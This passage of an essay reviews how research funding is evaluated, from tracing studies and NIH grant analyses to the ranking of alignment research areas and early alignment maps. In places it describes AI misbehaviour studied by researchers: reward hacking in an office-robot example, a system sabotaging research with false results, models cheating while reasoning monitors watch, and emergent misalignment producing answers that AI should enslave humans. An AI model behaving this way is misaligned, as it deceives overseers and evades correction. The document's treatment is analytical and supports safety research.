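- magnetic ferrites, which are materials used in computer memories;
- the video tape recorder;
- the contraceptive pill;
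- the electron microscope;
- matrix isolation, a way of studying unstable molecules by trapping them in a frozen gas.

The researchers followed some of these histories back to the 1850s. The history of ferrites, for example, starts with work on the chemistry of crystals. About 70% of the events they counted were "non-mission" research, done without a practical goal. Such research was most common 20 to 30 years before the innovation.

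The physiologist Julius Comroe and the anaesthetist Robert Dripps did the same for medicine in *Scientific Basis for the Support of Biomedical Science* (1976). They asked doctors to choose the ten most important recent advances, such as open-heart surgery, in treating heart and lung disease. With consultants, they then picked out 529 key articles that had made these advances possible. In 41% of the articles, the scientists had shown no interest in a clinical problem when they did the work.

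Choosing the key articles took a lot of judgement, and other people might have chosen differently. In *Basic Research and Health* (2003), Grant, Green and Mason tried to repeat the study and concluded that its method was neither repeatable nor reliable. The 41% figure is therefore best read as the opinion of well-informed people who wanted to make a case for basic research.

A more recent study took some precautions against this problem. Its researchers, including Mark Fishman of Harvard, used other scientists' existing list of the 28 "most transformative" drugs of 1985 to 2009, and repeatedly checked their own classifications with outside experts. According to Harvard Gazette's *Most transformative meds originate in curiosity-driven science, evidence says* (2018), they traced eight in ten of the drugs to fundamental discoveries. This measures something different from Comroe and Dripps's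 41%, because a drug counts if a fundamental discovery lies anywhere in its history, even if most of the later work aimed at making a medicine.

### Why the counts disagree

| | Hindsight | TRACES | Comroe and Dripps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 20 weapons and military systems | 5 innovations | 10 advances in heart and lung medicine |
| Earliest research counted | 1945 | 1850s | No fixed limit |
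| Unit | Event | Event | Key article |
| Main sponsor | Defense Department | National Science Foundation | National Heart and Lung Institute |
| Share not aimed at the eventual kind of use | 0.3% undirected science | About 70% non-mission | 41% with no clinical aim |

Hindsight's 1945 cutoff probably explains more of its disagreement with TRACES than anything else. In TRACES, non-mission research peaked 20 to 30 years before the innovation. For a missile designed in 1960, that peak would fall between 1930 and 1940, before the cutoff. Hindsight's own figures support this explanation, since some results of undirected research took 20 years or more to reach a weapon, compared with about nine for basic research on an assigned problem.

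Sherwin and Isenson accepted this, writing that their results did not call into question the value of undirected science over 50 years or more. In their view, such science mostly reaches engineers in condensed form, as established theory or through textbooks, handbooks and university courses. An engineer who uses Maxwell's equations to design a radar antenna depends on research from the 1860s, but Hindsight did not record that research as an event. The Office of Technology Assessment later observed that innovations tend to depend on decades-old results, often from seemingly unrelated fields.

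The share of an advance that comes from undirected research therefore has no single correct value. It generally rises as the researcher looks further back, and almost any technology would eventually trace back to pure science. A funder who needs results within ten years has reason to give Hindsight more weight, as long as the basic theory already exists. That condition is easier to meet for missiles, which rely on well-established physics, than for alignment, where researchers still disagree about what some of the main concepts mean.

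The studies also counted different things. TRACES stopped each history at the point of innovation, while Hindsight included research that solved problems after development had started, and such research usually has a definite purpose. Hindsight classified the development of a new material as technology, but it could reasonably count as non-mission research under the categories in TRACES. Both studies counted each event once, regardless of its importance, so the transistor, one of Hindsight's few events in basic science, had the same weight as a small improvement to a torpedo.

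The choice of cases also mattered. The Hindsight teams preferred weapons that had a comparable predecessor, and looked only at what had changed. This favoured improvements to a known design, where engineers can say what they need. TRACES covered larger departures from earlier technology. Two of its five innovations, the electron microscope and matrix isolation, are tools that scientists use in their own research, so it isn't surprising that basic science contributed a great deal to them.

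Each sponsor received a result that supported the kind of research it funded. That doesn't prove anyone was dishonest, and the Hindsight report repeatedly warned readers not to use it against basic science. But the researchers had to choose the cases, the period and the definitions, and reasonable choices could lead to either conclusion.

### Starting from the grant

A better design starts with the funding and follows it forward, so that it also counts research that led nowhere. This is easiest in medicine. Sampat's *Taking Stock* explains that researchers can link records of American medical grants to papers, then to patents, and finally to approved drugs.

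Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues (2019), in *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting*, used these records to study the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of medical research. They asked how many company patents result from additional NIH money, and whether those patents concern the disease the money was meant for. Simply comparing well-funded and poorly funded areas would be misleading, because both NIH and drug companies may put money into whichever areas look promising.

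They solved this problem with a quirk in the way NIH awards grants. Committees of scientists, each covering a field such as cell signalling, score the proposals and rank them. Separate institutes, most of them devoted to a disease or part of the body, then fund the proposals in order of rank until their money runs out. Proposals just above and just below the cutoff are of similar quality, so which of them get funded is nearly random.

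Suppose the cancer institute receives six proposals on cell signalling close to its funding cutoff. On average, three would get money. If four do, the area has received one more grant than expected, worth about $1.6 million at the average size. Azoulay and colleagues calculated these windfalls for thousands of combinations of disease, scientific field and year, using the 25 proposals on either side of each cutoff. They then compared later patents in lucky and unlucky areas. A windfall in one year did not predict another in the next, as one would expect if windfalls were random.

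They estimated that an extra $10 million led to about 2.7 more company patents. This is a marginal value, which tracing studies can't provide. It is quite uncertain, with a 95% range from about zero to 5.3.

The same $10 million produced about 1.4 patents for the disease the institute had funded and 2.2 for other diseases. These separate estimates don't add up to the overall figure, and each has a wide margin of error. When Azoulay and colleagues compared areas without using the windfalls, they found more patents for the same disease (2.7) than for others (2.3). The safest reading is that about half of the benefit went to diseases other than the one funded. A study of cell division in frog embryos, for example, might help research on both cancer and ageing.

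The study counts only benefits that lead to patents, so it misses research that changed how doctors treat patients without producing a new product. It also relies on the papers that patents cite, and companies sometimes cite a paper for legal reasons without having used it. These errors affect the total more clearly than the split between diseases.

*Unexpectedness in medical research* (Aslan, Yaqub and colleagues, 2024) measured the same kind of crossing one step earlier, between grants and papers. NIH labels each grant with categories from a list of nearly 300, such as particular diseases or types of research. Aslan and colleagues trained software to assign these labels from the grants' summaries, then used it to label the papers the grants produced. The study covered about 91,000 grants and 1.25 million grant-paper pairs.

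| | NIH's own categories | Similar categories combined |
|---|---|---|
| Papers with at least one category that their grant lacked | 70% | 58% |
| Average share of a paper's categories that its grant lacked | 40% | 33% |
| Papers with no category in common with their grant | 13% | 11% |

People could cite the 70% as evidence that research can't be directed, or the 13% as evidence that it can. Most papers were only partly on target. The software's mistakes explain only a little of the crossing, since allowing for them reduced the 70% to 66%.

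The amount of crossing also depends on how finely the funder divides the subject. When Aslan and colleagues combined similar categories into 32 groups, the share of papers with an unexpected category fell by 12 percentage points, although the research was the same. If NIH had only one category, nothing could cross. Like the splitting effect, crossing partly reflects how the categories were drawn, so a higher rate in a detailed alignment tree than in a simple one doesn't show that the detailed tree describes the field less well.

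Loose links such as citations also make crossing between diseases look more common than it is among the discoveries most directly responsible for a drug. Bhaven Sampat, who took part in both of these studies, had earlier looked at drugs. According to a review on Jotwell, a website where legal scholars discuss new research, nearly half of the drugs had some link to a grant for a different disease. But among drugs that were developed from patents NIH-funded researchers owned and that led back to a grant for a particular disease, only 23% were first approved for a different one.

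An alignment funder could make the same measurement on its own grants by asking people which branches each paper helps, without telling them which branch it was funded under. If most interpretability papers also helped with detecting failures, the two branches would be a poor way to divide a budget.

### Crossing categories and losing advances

There is good evidence from medicine that advances often cross the categories of a plan. Such evidence doesn't show that planning reduces the number of advances, though people often cite it as if it did. A plan could produce more advances than its alternatives even if many of those advances crossed its categories.

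Suppose a funder with a plan gets ten advances, six of them outside the category it paid for. Planning helped if the same money would have produced eight advances without a plan, and did harm if it would have produced fifteen. The crossing rate is 60% either way, so the funder can't use it to work out whether planning helped.

A paper can also fall into an unexpected category even though no one was surprised. The scientists may have known from the start that their work applied to two diseases but mentioned only one in the proposal. Some NIH institutes also deliberately support basic research that isn't aimed at a single disease. According to the Research on Research Institute's *Why researchers change direction*, much less is known about why these shifts happen than about how common they are. Sampat and Yaqub accordingly called serendipity "a hypothesis, not a fact" at the start of their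 work on NIH.

Yaqub (2016) classified examples of serendipity, many from the archives of the sociologist Robert Merton, and concluded that they don't necessarily strengthen the case for basic research or weaken the case for targeted research. People often find one thing while looking for another, and some would have found nothing if they hadn't been looking. For example, the discovery that normal cells contain a relative of the cancer gene src came partly from a programme looking for a leukaemia virus.

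Tracing studies have a further weakness, because they leave out failures. The invented figures below show why this matters.

| | Untargeted projects | Targeted projects |
|---|---|---|
| Projects funded | 800 | 200 |
| Projects that led to an advance | 14 | 6 |
| Share of all advances | 70% | 30% |
| Chance that a project led to an advance | 1.75% | 3% |

A tracing study would find the 20 advances and report that 70% of them came from untargeted research, much as TRACES did. But a targeted project was almost twice as likely to succeed, so the 70% figure might mislead a reader into thinking that funders should support more untargeted research. If those rates stayed the same, moving 100 projects from untargeted to targeted research would raise the expected number of advances from 20 to 21.25. The difference in success rates appears only when the 980 failed projects are counted, and a tracing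 study leaves them out.

Conversely, if nearly all the projects had been targeted, nearly all the advances would have come from targeted research, even if it was much less productive than untargeted research. Hindsight's comparison with spending was therefore an improvement, although it covered only who had paid for the research. Between 2004 and 2006, Chait, Lyons and colleagues applied the method again, to the Abrams tank, the Apache helicopter and two missiles. All four had gone into full production, so these studies too can show what successful weapons had in common, but not whether cancelled weapons had the same features.

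Studying failures as well would still leave open what would have happened without a particular piece of research. An advance may depend on a discovery that someone else was about to make. Two laboratories independently discovered reverse transcriptase in 1970, so the loss of either one's grant might have delayed biology very little. Lehman and Stanley avoided this problem in their maze experiments on novelty search because they could run the same maze again with a different method, which is impossible with the history of medicine.

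A 2025 study by Pierre Azoulay, Matthew Clancy, Danielle Li and Bhaven Sampat comes closer to examining what would have happened with less NIH funding. Clancy explains in *What if the NIH had been 40% smaller?* that they used old review scores to identify the lowest-ranked 40% of grants from 1980 to 2007, which a smaller budget would have eliminated. They then looked for links between those grants and drugs approved in this century. According to Times Higher Education's *‘Alternative history’ shows half of drugs affected by smaller NIH*, 286 of 557 drugs had patents that cited research from those grants. Only 40 had a patent that directly acknowledged NIH support, and 14 of those acknowledged one of the lowest-ranked grants.

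Not all of the 286 drugs would have disappeared, since a patent can cite a paper that its inventors didn't need. The smaller group of 40 drugs is better evidence of how well experts rank research. If review scores were useless for predicting which grants would contribute to a drug, the lowest-ranked 40% of grants should appear behind roughly 40% of these drugs, or somewhat more if some drugs drew on several grants. They appear behind 14 of the 40, or 35%. With so few drugs, the difference could easily be chance, so there is little sign that the reviewers could tell which of the funded grants would matter. That is a reason to distrust fine distinctions between good proposals, but it is weaker evidence about bad ones, because the study didn't cover proposals that NIH had rejected.

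There is less evidence on whether targeting reduces the number of advances, but what exists does not suggest a large loss. *The Applied Value of Public Investments in Biomedical Research*, a 2017 study by Li, Azoulay and Sampat, started with NIH grants and tracked what came of them, so it included the failures. According to *NIH funding helps generate private-sector patents* (2017), an MIT announcement, about 35% of grants oriented towards a disease led to patents, compared with 30% of the others. But research with an obvious use may be easier to patent, and the two groups of grants could differ in many other ways.

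NIH sometimes asks for proposals on a topic that its officials have chosen, which is closer to planning from the top than labelling a grant with a disease. Aslan and colleagues had expected papers from these grants to stay closer to the grants' categories. Instead, the papers were about 4 percentage points more likely to fall in an unexpected category, after adjusting for features such as the size of the grant. So targeted calls don't seem to prevent research from spreading into other areas. Aslan and colleagues also cite Kyle Myers's finding that such grants produced papers at three times the rate of grants for which scientists chose the topic. However, officials may have picked topics that were ready for quick progress, and more papers don't necessarily mean more advances.

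Azoulay and colleagues left most of these targeted grants out of their study because special committees review them. They say later work could use the same method to study whether more or less targeted research has the greater impact. If NIH ranked the two kinds of proposal separately and funded each list down to a cutoff, researchers could compare what an extra $10 million achieves in each.

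## How alignment research areas are scored and funded now

Funders of alignment research have no records like those connecting NIH grants to patents and drugs, so they mostly rely on what experts expect. Some groups collect scores for each research area, while others publish a list of problems, or an argument with gaps in it, without numbers.

### The 2025 expert survey

O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, divided technical research on AI reliability and security into 20 categories and 105 areas. The list covers most alignment research, as well as subjects such as privacy and data centre security. They invited 515 researchers, many of whom had written papers used as examples of an area, and 53 took part between December 2024 and March 2025. About half of those who described their jobs were academics, and only one worked for a government.

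Participants chose the categories they knew and said how far they agreed, from 1 to 5, with two statements about each area. The importance statement was that solving the area's main problems, and using the solutions, would significantly reduce the risk of AI causing more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage. The tractability statement was that an extra $10 million over two years would lead to significant, measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues then multiplied the average scores:

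promise = importance × tractability

The table shows the top six areas, the bottom two and some others that matter here. The number of ratings is in brackets.

| Rank | Area | Importance | Tractability | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Forecasting new abilities as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| 2 | Tests for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
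| 3 | Tests for deception, scheming and persuasion | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
| 4 | Monitoring AI agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
| 5 | Tests of hacking ability | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 |
| 6 | Detecting hidden abilities | 4.38 (16) | 4.25 (16) | 18.59 |
| 32 | Debate | 4.10 (10) | 3.50 (10) | 14.35 |
| 44 | Access control for model weights and interfaces | 4.75 (4) | 2.75 (4) | 13.06 |
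| 47 | Amplification | 4.00 (9) | 3.22 (9) | 12.89 |
| 59 | Embedded agency | 3.55 (11) | 3.09 (11) | 10.96 |
| 75 | Hidden biases of training algorithms | 2.67 (3) | 2.33 (3) | 6.22 |
| 76 | Mathematics of how training finds a solution | 2.00 (3) | 2.33 (3) | 4.67 |

Practical testing and monitoring scored highest, and general theory of why neural networks learn scored lowest. Amplification, which Christiano spent most of his time on in 2019, came 47th of the 76 ranked areas. The experts considered it important but doubted that $10 million would produce much progress in two years.

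Promise is a better guide to marginal value than a relevance number because it includes tractability, which concerns the effect of additional money. Promise still matches marginal value only partly, because importance describes the benefit of solving an area completely, and $10 million might solve only a small part of it.

### How much the ranking depends on the list and the formula

The ranked areas received between 3 and 16 ratings on each question, and four of the top five received only three or four. At least one person rated the top area's tractability but not its importance. If that person had rated its importance a 3, the average would have fallen from 5.00 to 4.50, and the area would have tied for fourth place. The high rank of detecting hidden abilities is more reliable, because 16 people rated it and mostly agreed.

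Twelve people rated the tractability of AI systems designed so that someone can prove they are safe. Their ratings averaged 3.33 on a five-point scale, with a standard deviation of about 1.7, so the area's 45th place reflects strong disagreement more than shared indifference.

O'Brien and colleagues wrote that their list of the 15 most promising areas included only areas that averaged at least 4 on both questions. But two of the 15 scored below 4 on tractability, at 3.86 and 3.50. Applying the cutoff would remove the safety of interactions between AI agents and the study of how language models reason. Communication protocols and aligning AI with people who hold different values would replace them.

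Adding the average importance and tractability scores instead of multiplying them leaves the top of the ranking almost unchanged. Dropping tractability changes the ranking much more, and access control, for example, would rise from 44th to joint third on importance alone.

The scores are harder to turn into a budget. The top area's promise score is about 4.6 times the bottom one's, but "strongly agree" isn't a measured quantity. If each extra point stood for three times as much value, the order would hardly change, but the top area would be worth over 200 times as much as the bottom one. The survey gives no reason to prefer either ratio.

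Scores in this survey don't have to add up to one, which avoids some faults of relevance trees. Adding an area can't reverse the order of two others, and splitting an area doesn't automatically reduce the scores of its parts. But each part of a split area takes its own place in the ranking. The top ten lists tests of hacking ability separately from measurement of the threat it poses, and also includes two areas on systems of several AI agents. If a funder merged each pair, two more areas would fit in the top ten.

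O'Brien and colleagues excluded 29 areas that received two or fewer ratings on at least one question. These included tests of whether AI can automate AI research and every area under fairness, accountability, ethics and privacy. Participants also suggested 16 research directions that were not on the list.

Different people also rated different areas, so an area with generous raters can score above an equally valuable one with stricter raters. Participants may have favoured their own work, and O'Brien and colleagues couldn't check because the answers were anonymous. Some clearly didn't, since the three people who rated the mathematics of training gave it an average of 2.00 for importance.

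The survey's main limitation is that it measured opinion, not the return on research. Its tractability scores are forecasts, though, so they can be checked. A funder who put $10 million into several of the areas in early 2025 could compare those areas' progress with the scores in 2027, using measures of progress chosen in advance.

For *AI Security Priorities* (2026), more than 20 experts chose the ten most important and the ten most cost-effective priorities for AI security, and seven others judged how hard each would be to carry out. The cost-effectiveness score also accounted for how much people were already doing, and the organizers merged closely related priorities. The security company Irregular reports in *Introducing AI Security Priorities* (2026) that the most cost-effective priorities were shared resources, assessment protocols and incident response, while many of the most important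 ones were among the hardest to achieve. A funder would therefore make quite different plans depending on which list they used.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) drew on 272 experts, who judged how severe various risks were, who was vulnerable and who should be responsible. They did not judge whether the risks could be reduced, so their ranking reflects only perceived danger. Research on a severe risk may be a poor use of money if nobody has a promising way to reduce that risk.

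### Gaps in a safety argument

UK AISI takes its research problems from the gaps in its safety cases. Its team tries to restate these gaps as well-defined problems in existing fields, such as theoretical computer science, then looks for people with the right expertise.

Its worked example, *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), concerns an AI system that does research inside an AI company and could sabotage the work by reporting false results. People may be unable to judge such a system's work directly. As Pfau describes it, the usual approach is to train a model on tasks where people can check the answers and hope that it behaves well on the rest. In the sketch, developers instead train the system through debate, with another capable system pointing out its errors. The argument has four claims:

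1. The system has become good at the debate game.
2. A system that is good at the game is mostly honest.
3. The system will not become much less honest while in use.
4. The company can tolerate occasional errors.

These claims form an AND node, so the argument needs all four to hold. If a system can win debates by making arguments too complicated for the judge to follow, the second claim fails, and the argument fails with it, however strong the evidence for the other three. This gives researchers a clear reason to work on the rules of debate, even without any weights.

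A safety case can show only what a particular approach needs, so UK AISI's method leaves a large decision, which approach to choose, to judgement. The institute put a lot of work into debate, for example, which the 2025 survey ranked 32nd. That ranking doesn't show that the choice was wrong, especially as the survey's question about two years and $10 million disadvantaged longer projects.

The sketches are also tentative. UK AISI's *Safety cases at AISI* said that nobody could yet write a full safety case for models far more advanced than existing ones. The institute was unsure how structured these safety cases should be, and expected the crucial details to depend on scientific debate about experiments.

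UK AISI's fund, the Alignment Project, supports work on two broad challenges, which the institute's *Our priority research areas* describes as stopping AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even if they try to, and designing systems that don't try. Success at either would prevent the harm, so they are close to an OR node. The institute's list of problems covers debate and related methods in the most detail, but UK AISI also invites proposals on other problems.

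In February 2026, the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* announced the first grants, totalling about £27 million for 60 projects in eight countries, or roughly £450,000 per project. It also promised a second round. UK AISI has since said it is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expects to offer other academic grants.

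### Consensus lists and funding calls

More than 100 people from 11 countries contributed to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025). The organizers combined research proposals from earlier lists, including lists from UK AISI, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and revised the result until it reflected broad agreement. They divided the research into three areas: assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems and controlling systems after release.

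*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) added a fourth group, societal resilience, because growing misuse and accidents had shown that prevention was not enough. This group includes responding to incidents and quickly repairing vulnerable software. The paper also prioritizes measuring how far AI is automating AI research. A similar subject had too few ratings to be ranked in the 2025 survey.

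The 2026 version sorts much of the same research again, by policy problem. Monitoring the wider AI ecosystem appears under six of the seven problems, from cyberattacks to loss of control. A funder who gave each problem its own budget could pay for similar monitoring research six times, or not at all if each programme left it to the others. Bengio and colleagues partly deal with this by listing several kinds of work that help with every problem.

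They also make some judgements about marginal value without numbers. For preventing AI-generated images of child abuse, they consider the science fairly mature and say the main obstacle is getting developers to adopt common standards. More research money may therefore do less good there than better enforcement, even though the harm is severe.

A list that many experts agree on is useful to governments, but it tends to favour work that most of those experts already accept. A speculative idea that ten people think is essential and ninety think is hopeless would probably be left off. Scores for some areas varied widely in the 2025 survey, which suggests that such splits are common.

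Google DeepMind's 2025 paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* sorts the dangers into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks, and focuses on the first two. To address misalignment, it proposes training models to be aligned, and restricting and monitoring them in case the training fails. Each defence backs up the other, but both may fail together, because a model that can fool its trainers may also be able to fool a monitor.

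Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder, used a simpler method in a call that closed in April 2025, for which it planned to spend $40 million. It listed 21 research areas and marked the ones it especially wanted to support. The marks showed applicants which areas it preferred, but not by how much. O'Brien and colleagues mention two of the 21 areas, experiments on models that pretend to be aligned and tests of whether models can hide dangerous behaviour.

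The survey's ranking of areas may not hold for smaller budgets. Giving $10 million to each of its 15 most promising areas would cost $150 million, nearly four times Open Philanthropy's budget for the call. A funder with $2 million for each area would need to know what that amount could achieve.

### Research that also makes AI more capable

*Open Problems in AI X-Risk* (Hendrycks and Woodside, 2022) rates research areas on importance, neglectedness and tractability, using one to three dots for each. It describes four areas of alignment research: making AI systems honest, making them averse to gaining power, getting them to make moral decisions, and using AI for research in moral philosophy. All four have three dots each for importance and neglectedness. For tractability, moral philosophy has one dot and the others have two.

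They then asked how much progress in each area would speed up general AI capabilities. This matters if faster capabilities progress leaves less time to solve the remaining safety problems. They preferred research on honesty (whether a model reports what it believes) to research on truthfulness, because a model can become more truthful just by knowing more. They also preferred teaching models about wellbeing and fairness to training them on what users like, since users like smarter models.

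Suppose one project cuts the risk of disaster by 5 percentage points but speeds up dangerous capabilities enough to add 3 points. Another cuts the risk by 3 points and has no side effect. The first scores higher on importance, but the second has the larger net benefit, 3 points to 2. If other researchers would soon have made the same capability advance, the first project's side effect might add only half a point, which would make the first project the better choice. Judging net benefit therefore requires a difficult estimate of what would have happened without the project.

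Avoiding safety research that advances capabilities can conflict with reducing the alignment tax. Developers are more likely to adopt a safety method that makes their products more useful, but such a method is also more likely to advance capabilities. Hendrycks and Woodside expected research on making models averse to power not to advance capabilities, because this aversion restricts what a model can do. They acknowledged that the restrictions could make models less valuable, particularly to armed forces.

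One participant in the 2025 survey worried that research on forecasting new AI abilities, which ranked first, could help developers produce those abilities. The survey had no score for such side effects, so a funder who gave that concern enough weight might not rank this research first.

### Priorities hidden in definitions

How alignment is defined can set research priorities before anyone scores the problems, as Wei Dai argued about Christiano's narrow definition. In reply, Christiano withdrew a passage that had justified leaving some problems out because they were less urgent and probably needed totally different techniques.

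Only the difference in techniques justifies a boundary, because it suggests that separate teams could do the work. Urgency is a reason to give one side more money, and people can dispute it without changing the definition. Christiano still thought the problems were conceptually different, but said it wasn't obvious that alignment deserved higher priority. He also denied that he had moved one of Dai's examples, protecting human values from manipulation, out of alignment. People had already been using several vague definitions, he said, and some didn't include it. He did accept that the word's existing reputation made the choice of definition loaded.

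Funders make similar choices when they define their subject. Both the 2025 survey and the 2026 Singapore Consensus left out policy research. The survey's definition of severe harm also made it harder for work on small but widespread injustices to score well.

Methods, like definitions, can keep research from being considered for funding. *Whose Safety?* (2026) compared research on AI safety with research on AI ethics and found that 93.8% of safety papers used automated measurements, while about 1% studied people. Much of the research that documents harm to Black communities studies people and institutions, so a funder who accepts only automated measurements as safety evidence may never consider it.

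### Where the people and papers are

*Whose Safety?* also counted 2,182 safety papers from 2020 to 2025. Interpretability accounted for 34.9%, attacking models to find their weaknesses for 19.3%, alignment training for 18.2%, and all other areas for the remaining 28%.

The table compares staff numbers with a similar count, which covers 2,328 safety papers at three leading machine learning conferences from 2019 to mid-2026. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) provides the staff numbers and estimated that 604 full-time staff were doing technical safety work.

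| Area | Conference papers | Full-time staff |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 657 (28%) | 122 (20%) |
| Tests of dangerous abilities | 55 (2%) | 100 (17%) |
| Systems of several AI agents | 45 (2%) | 11 (2%) |
| Controlling models that may be misaligned | 9 (0.4%) | 11 (2%) |

Given its high ranks in the survey, testing looks badly neglected when measured by conference papers, but not when measured by staff numbers. Government institutes and specialist groups often publish their tests as reports rather than as conference papers. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025), which searched more widely, listed 34 papers on testing for particular abilities and 6 on tests for weapons of mass destruction. Its compilers spent only about two hours on each entry, so these numbers are rough too.

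*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* counts staff by putting each organization in a single category, so all 40 people it counts at Anthropic are under interpretability and all 50 at UK AISI under testing. Moving Anthropic to another category would cut the interpretability total by a third. The analysis took its figures from staff pages, LinkedIn and publications. One reader calculated from past revisions that the true total could be 50% to 100% higher.

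Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, roughly estimated that the people focused on safety at AI companies might fit on one transatlantic flight, which would be a few hundred people. The 2025 count had 85 at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind together. The difference may be partly due to growth and may also arise because "safety" can include staff who handle everyday misuse.

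A 2026 dispute showed how much the number of people counted as alignment researchers depends on the definition of alignment work. *PSA: Almost nobody is directly working on superintelligent alignment* excluded most current safety research as only indirectly helpful for aligning superintelligence. Its writers later called the original title unnecessarily provocative and accepted that whether much other work should count was debatable. A critic who included research on supervising and understanding today's models estimated that a few hundred people were doing direct alignment work.

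Funding is harder to divide by area, because a grant for testing AI agents may also pay for research on monitoring them. Open Philanthropy had given $25 million for tests of AI agents on realistic tasks, more than half the budget of its 2025 call for proposals in 21 areas. Testing may still deserve more, but an estimate of what more funding would add has to start from what funders already spend on it.

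These funders also don't control most published safety research. A search of 954 safety papers from the 2026 conferences found links to known safety organizations or funders in only 150. The search missed some links, but even a well-designed tree may directly guide only a small part of the field's research.

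## What earlier alignment trees foresaw and missed

Alignment researchers have been mapping their field for about ten years, long enough to compare the early maps with the work AI companies relied on by 2026. Four maps from 2016 to 2019 are useful for this comparison because each covered a large part of the problem.

### Four early maps

Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, chose five problems that researchers could start experimenting on at once. They explained each with an imaginary robot that cleans offices:

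- Negative side effects: the robot knocks over a vase because it can clean faster that way.
- Reward hacking: the robot gets a reward for seeing no mess, so it closes its eyes.
- Scalable oversight: people can't check every decision, so the robot has to learn from a few answers which stray objects are rubbish.
- Safe exploration: while trying out ways to mop, the robot puts a wet mop in an electrical outlet.
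- Distributional shift: the robot cleans an office with harsh chemicals that worked on a factory floor.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" groups its five problems by where the design goes wrong. Side effects and reward hacking come from a wrong objective. Scalable oversight is a problem when the right objective is impractical to check often. In safe exploration and distributional shift, the objective is right, but the system learns badly.

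Richard Mallah's map for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, covered far more. *The Landscape of AI Safety and Beneficence Research*, written for brainstorming at a 2017 conference, had five main parts: foundations, verification, validation (giving a system the right specification), security, and control (ways for operators to stay in charge of the system). The online version, *FLI AI Safety Research Landscape*, combined several existing research agendas and described how their topics connect, which a plain tree can't show.

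Mallah's foundations included decision theory, logical uncertainty and infinite ethics. These topics fit an earlier period when, according to *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, researchers modelled AI systems as rational agents that maximize expected value.

In *A Roadmap for Robust End-to-End Alignment*, Hoang (2018) aimed to divide alignment into "numerous more tractable subproblems". The roadmap splits an AI system into components that collect data, infer the state of the world, learn what people prefer, design rewards and act on them. Hoang thought that *Concrete Problems* was mostly about tolerating faults, and wanted a method that any company could add to its existing systems at little cost. In the fourth map, a tree from 2019, Christiano followed one path down to the alignment of learning systems.

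We score each map's foresight by how specifically it covers each advance. An advance is a named item if the map describes it closely enough for a reader to have started work on it. It falls under a broad heading if the map only has a label that covers it along with much else. It is absent if nothing on the map covers it.

### Where three advances came from

Learning from human preferences means training a system on people's choices between examples of its behaviour. Christiano, Leike and colleagues introduced the modern version in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). They showed people pairs of short video clips and asked which one was closer to the goal. A neural network learned to predict these choices, and its predictions served as the reward for a second network. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour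 of a person's time, without anyone having to write a formula for a good backflip.

*Concrete Problems* had described most of this a year earlier. Under scalable oversight, Amodei and colleagues proposed training a model to predict a reward that the system sees only occasionally. They cited earlier work that used human feedback as the reward, and suggested Atari games as a test. The 2017 team, which included Christiano and Amodei from the earlier paper, tested the method on Atari games.

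Its most important use was still a surprise. The 2016 examples were robots and games, but by 2022 OpenAI was using human preferences to make language models follow instructions. People preferred the answers of a model trained this way, with 1.3 billion parameters, to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Christiano later explained that he had worked on the method as a simple first step and as a building block for harder methods, and that he expected it to fail where people can't judge the results.

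Reading a model's written reasoning began outside alignment research. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), Wei and colleagues at Google set out to improve models' answers. They found that a large model solved 57% of a set of school maths problems, up from 18%, when the examples in its prompt included worked steps. They mentioned, as a side benefit, that the steps offer a window into how the model reached its answer.

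Companies later trained models to reason at length before answering, which gave safety researchers much more text to examine. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), OpenAI researchers had one model read another's reasoning during coding tasks. This monitor caught cheating far more often than one that saw only the actions. Safety researchers turned the reasoning into a monitoring tool, but companies had trained models to reason because it made them more capable. A planner in 2016 could hardly have listed this kind of monitoring as a subproblem, since no language model then wrote coherent reasoning.

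The third advance is the discovery that training a model on one narrow kind of bad behavior can make it misaligned more broadly. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which the assistant wrote code with security holes and did not tell the user. The examples contained nothing about ethics or AI. Yet on a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the trained model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, including that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave none.

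Betley and colleagues also changed the training examples so that the user asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a security class. The code was the same, but the broad misbehaviour did not appear. This suggests that the model learned from the apparent intention behind the code as well as the code itself.

They came across the effect while following up their own safety research on whether models can describe behaviour they learned in training. Before publishing, they showed other researchers a long list of possible results and asked how surprising each would be. The researchers rated the actual result highly surprising. So the early maps missed something that specialists still didn't expect in 2025.

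### Scoring the maps

For Mallah's map, the table uses the five main parts.

| Advance | *Concrete Problems* (2016) | Mallah (2017) | Hoang (2018) | Christiano (2019) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning from human preferences | Named | Broad heading: validation | Named | Named |
| Reading written reasoning | Broad heading: scalable oversight | Broad heading: control | Absent | Broad heading: build a better teacher |
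| Emergent misalignment | Broad heading: distributional shift | Broad heading: validation | Broad heading: corrupted training data | Broad heading: inner alignment |

Only three of the twelve entries are named items, and two of those appeared after the 2017 experiments had worked, so the record is weaker than the single missing entry suggests. The one clear forecast is in *Concrete Problems*. Mallah's map may have inherited that item from the agendas it combined, in which case it would not count as a second forecast.

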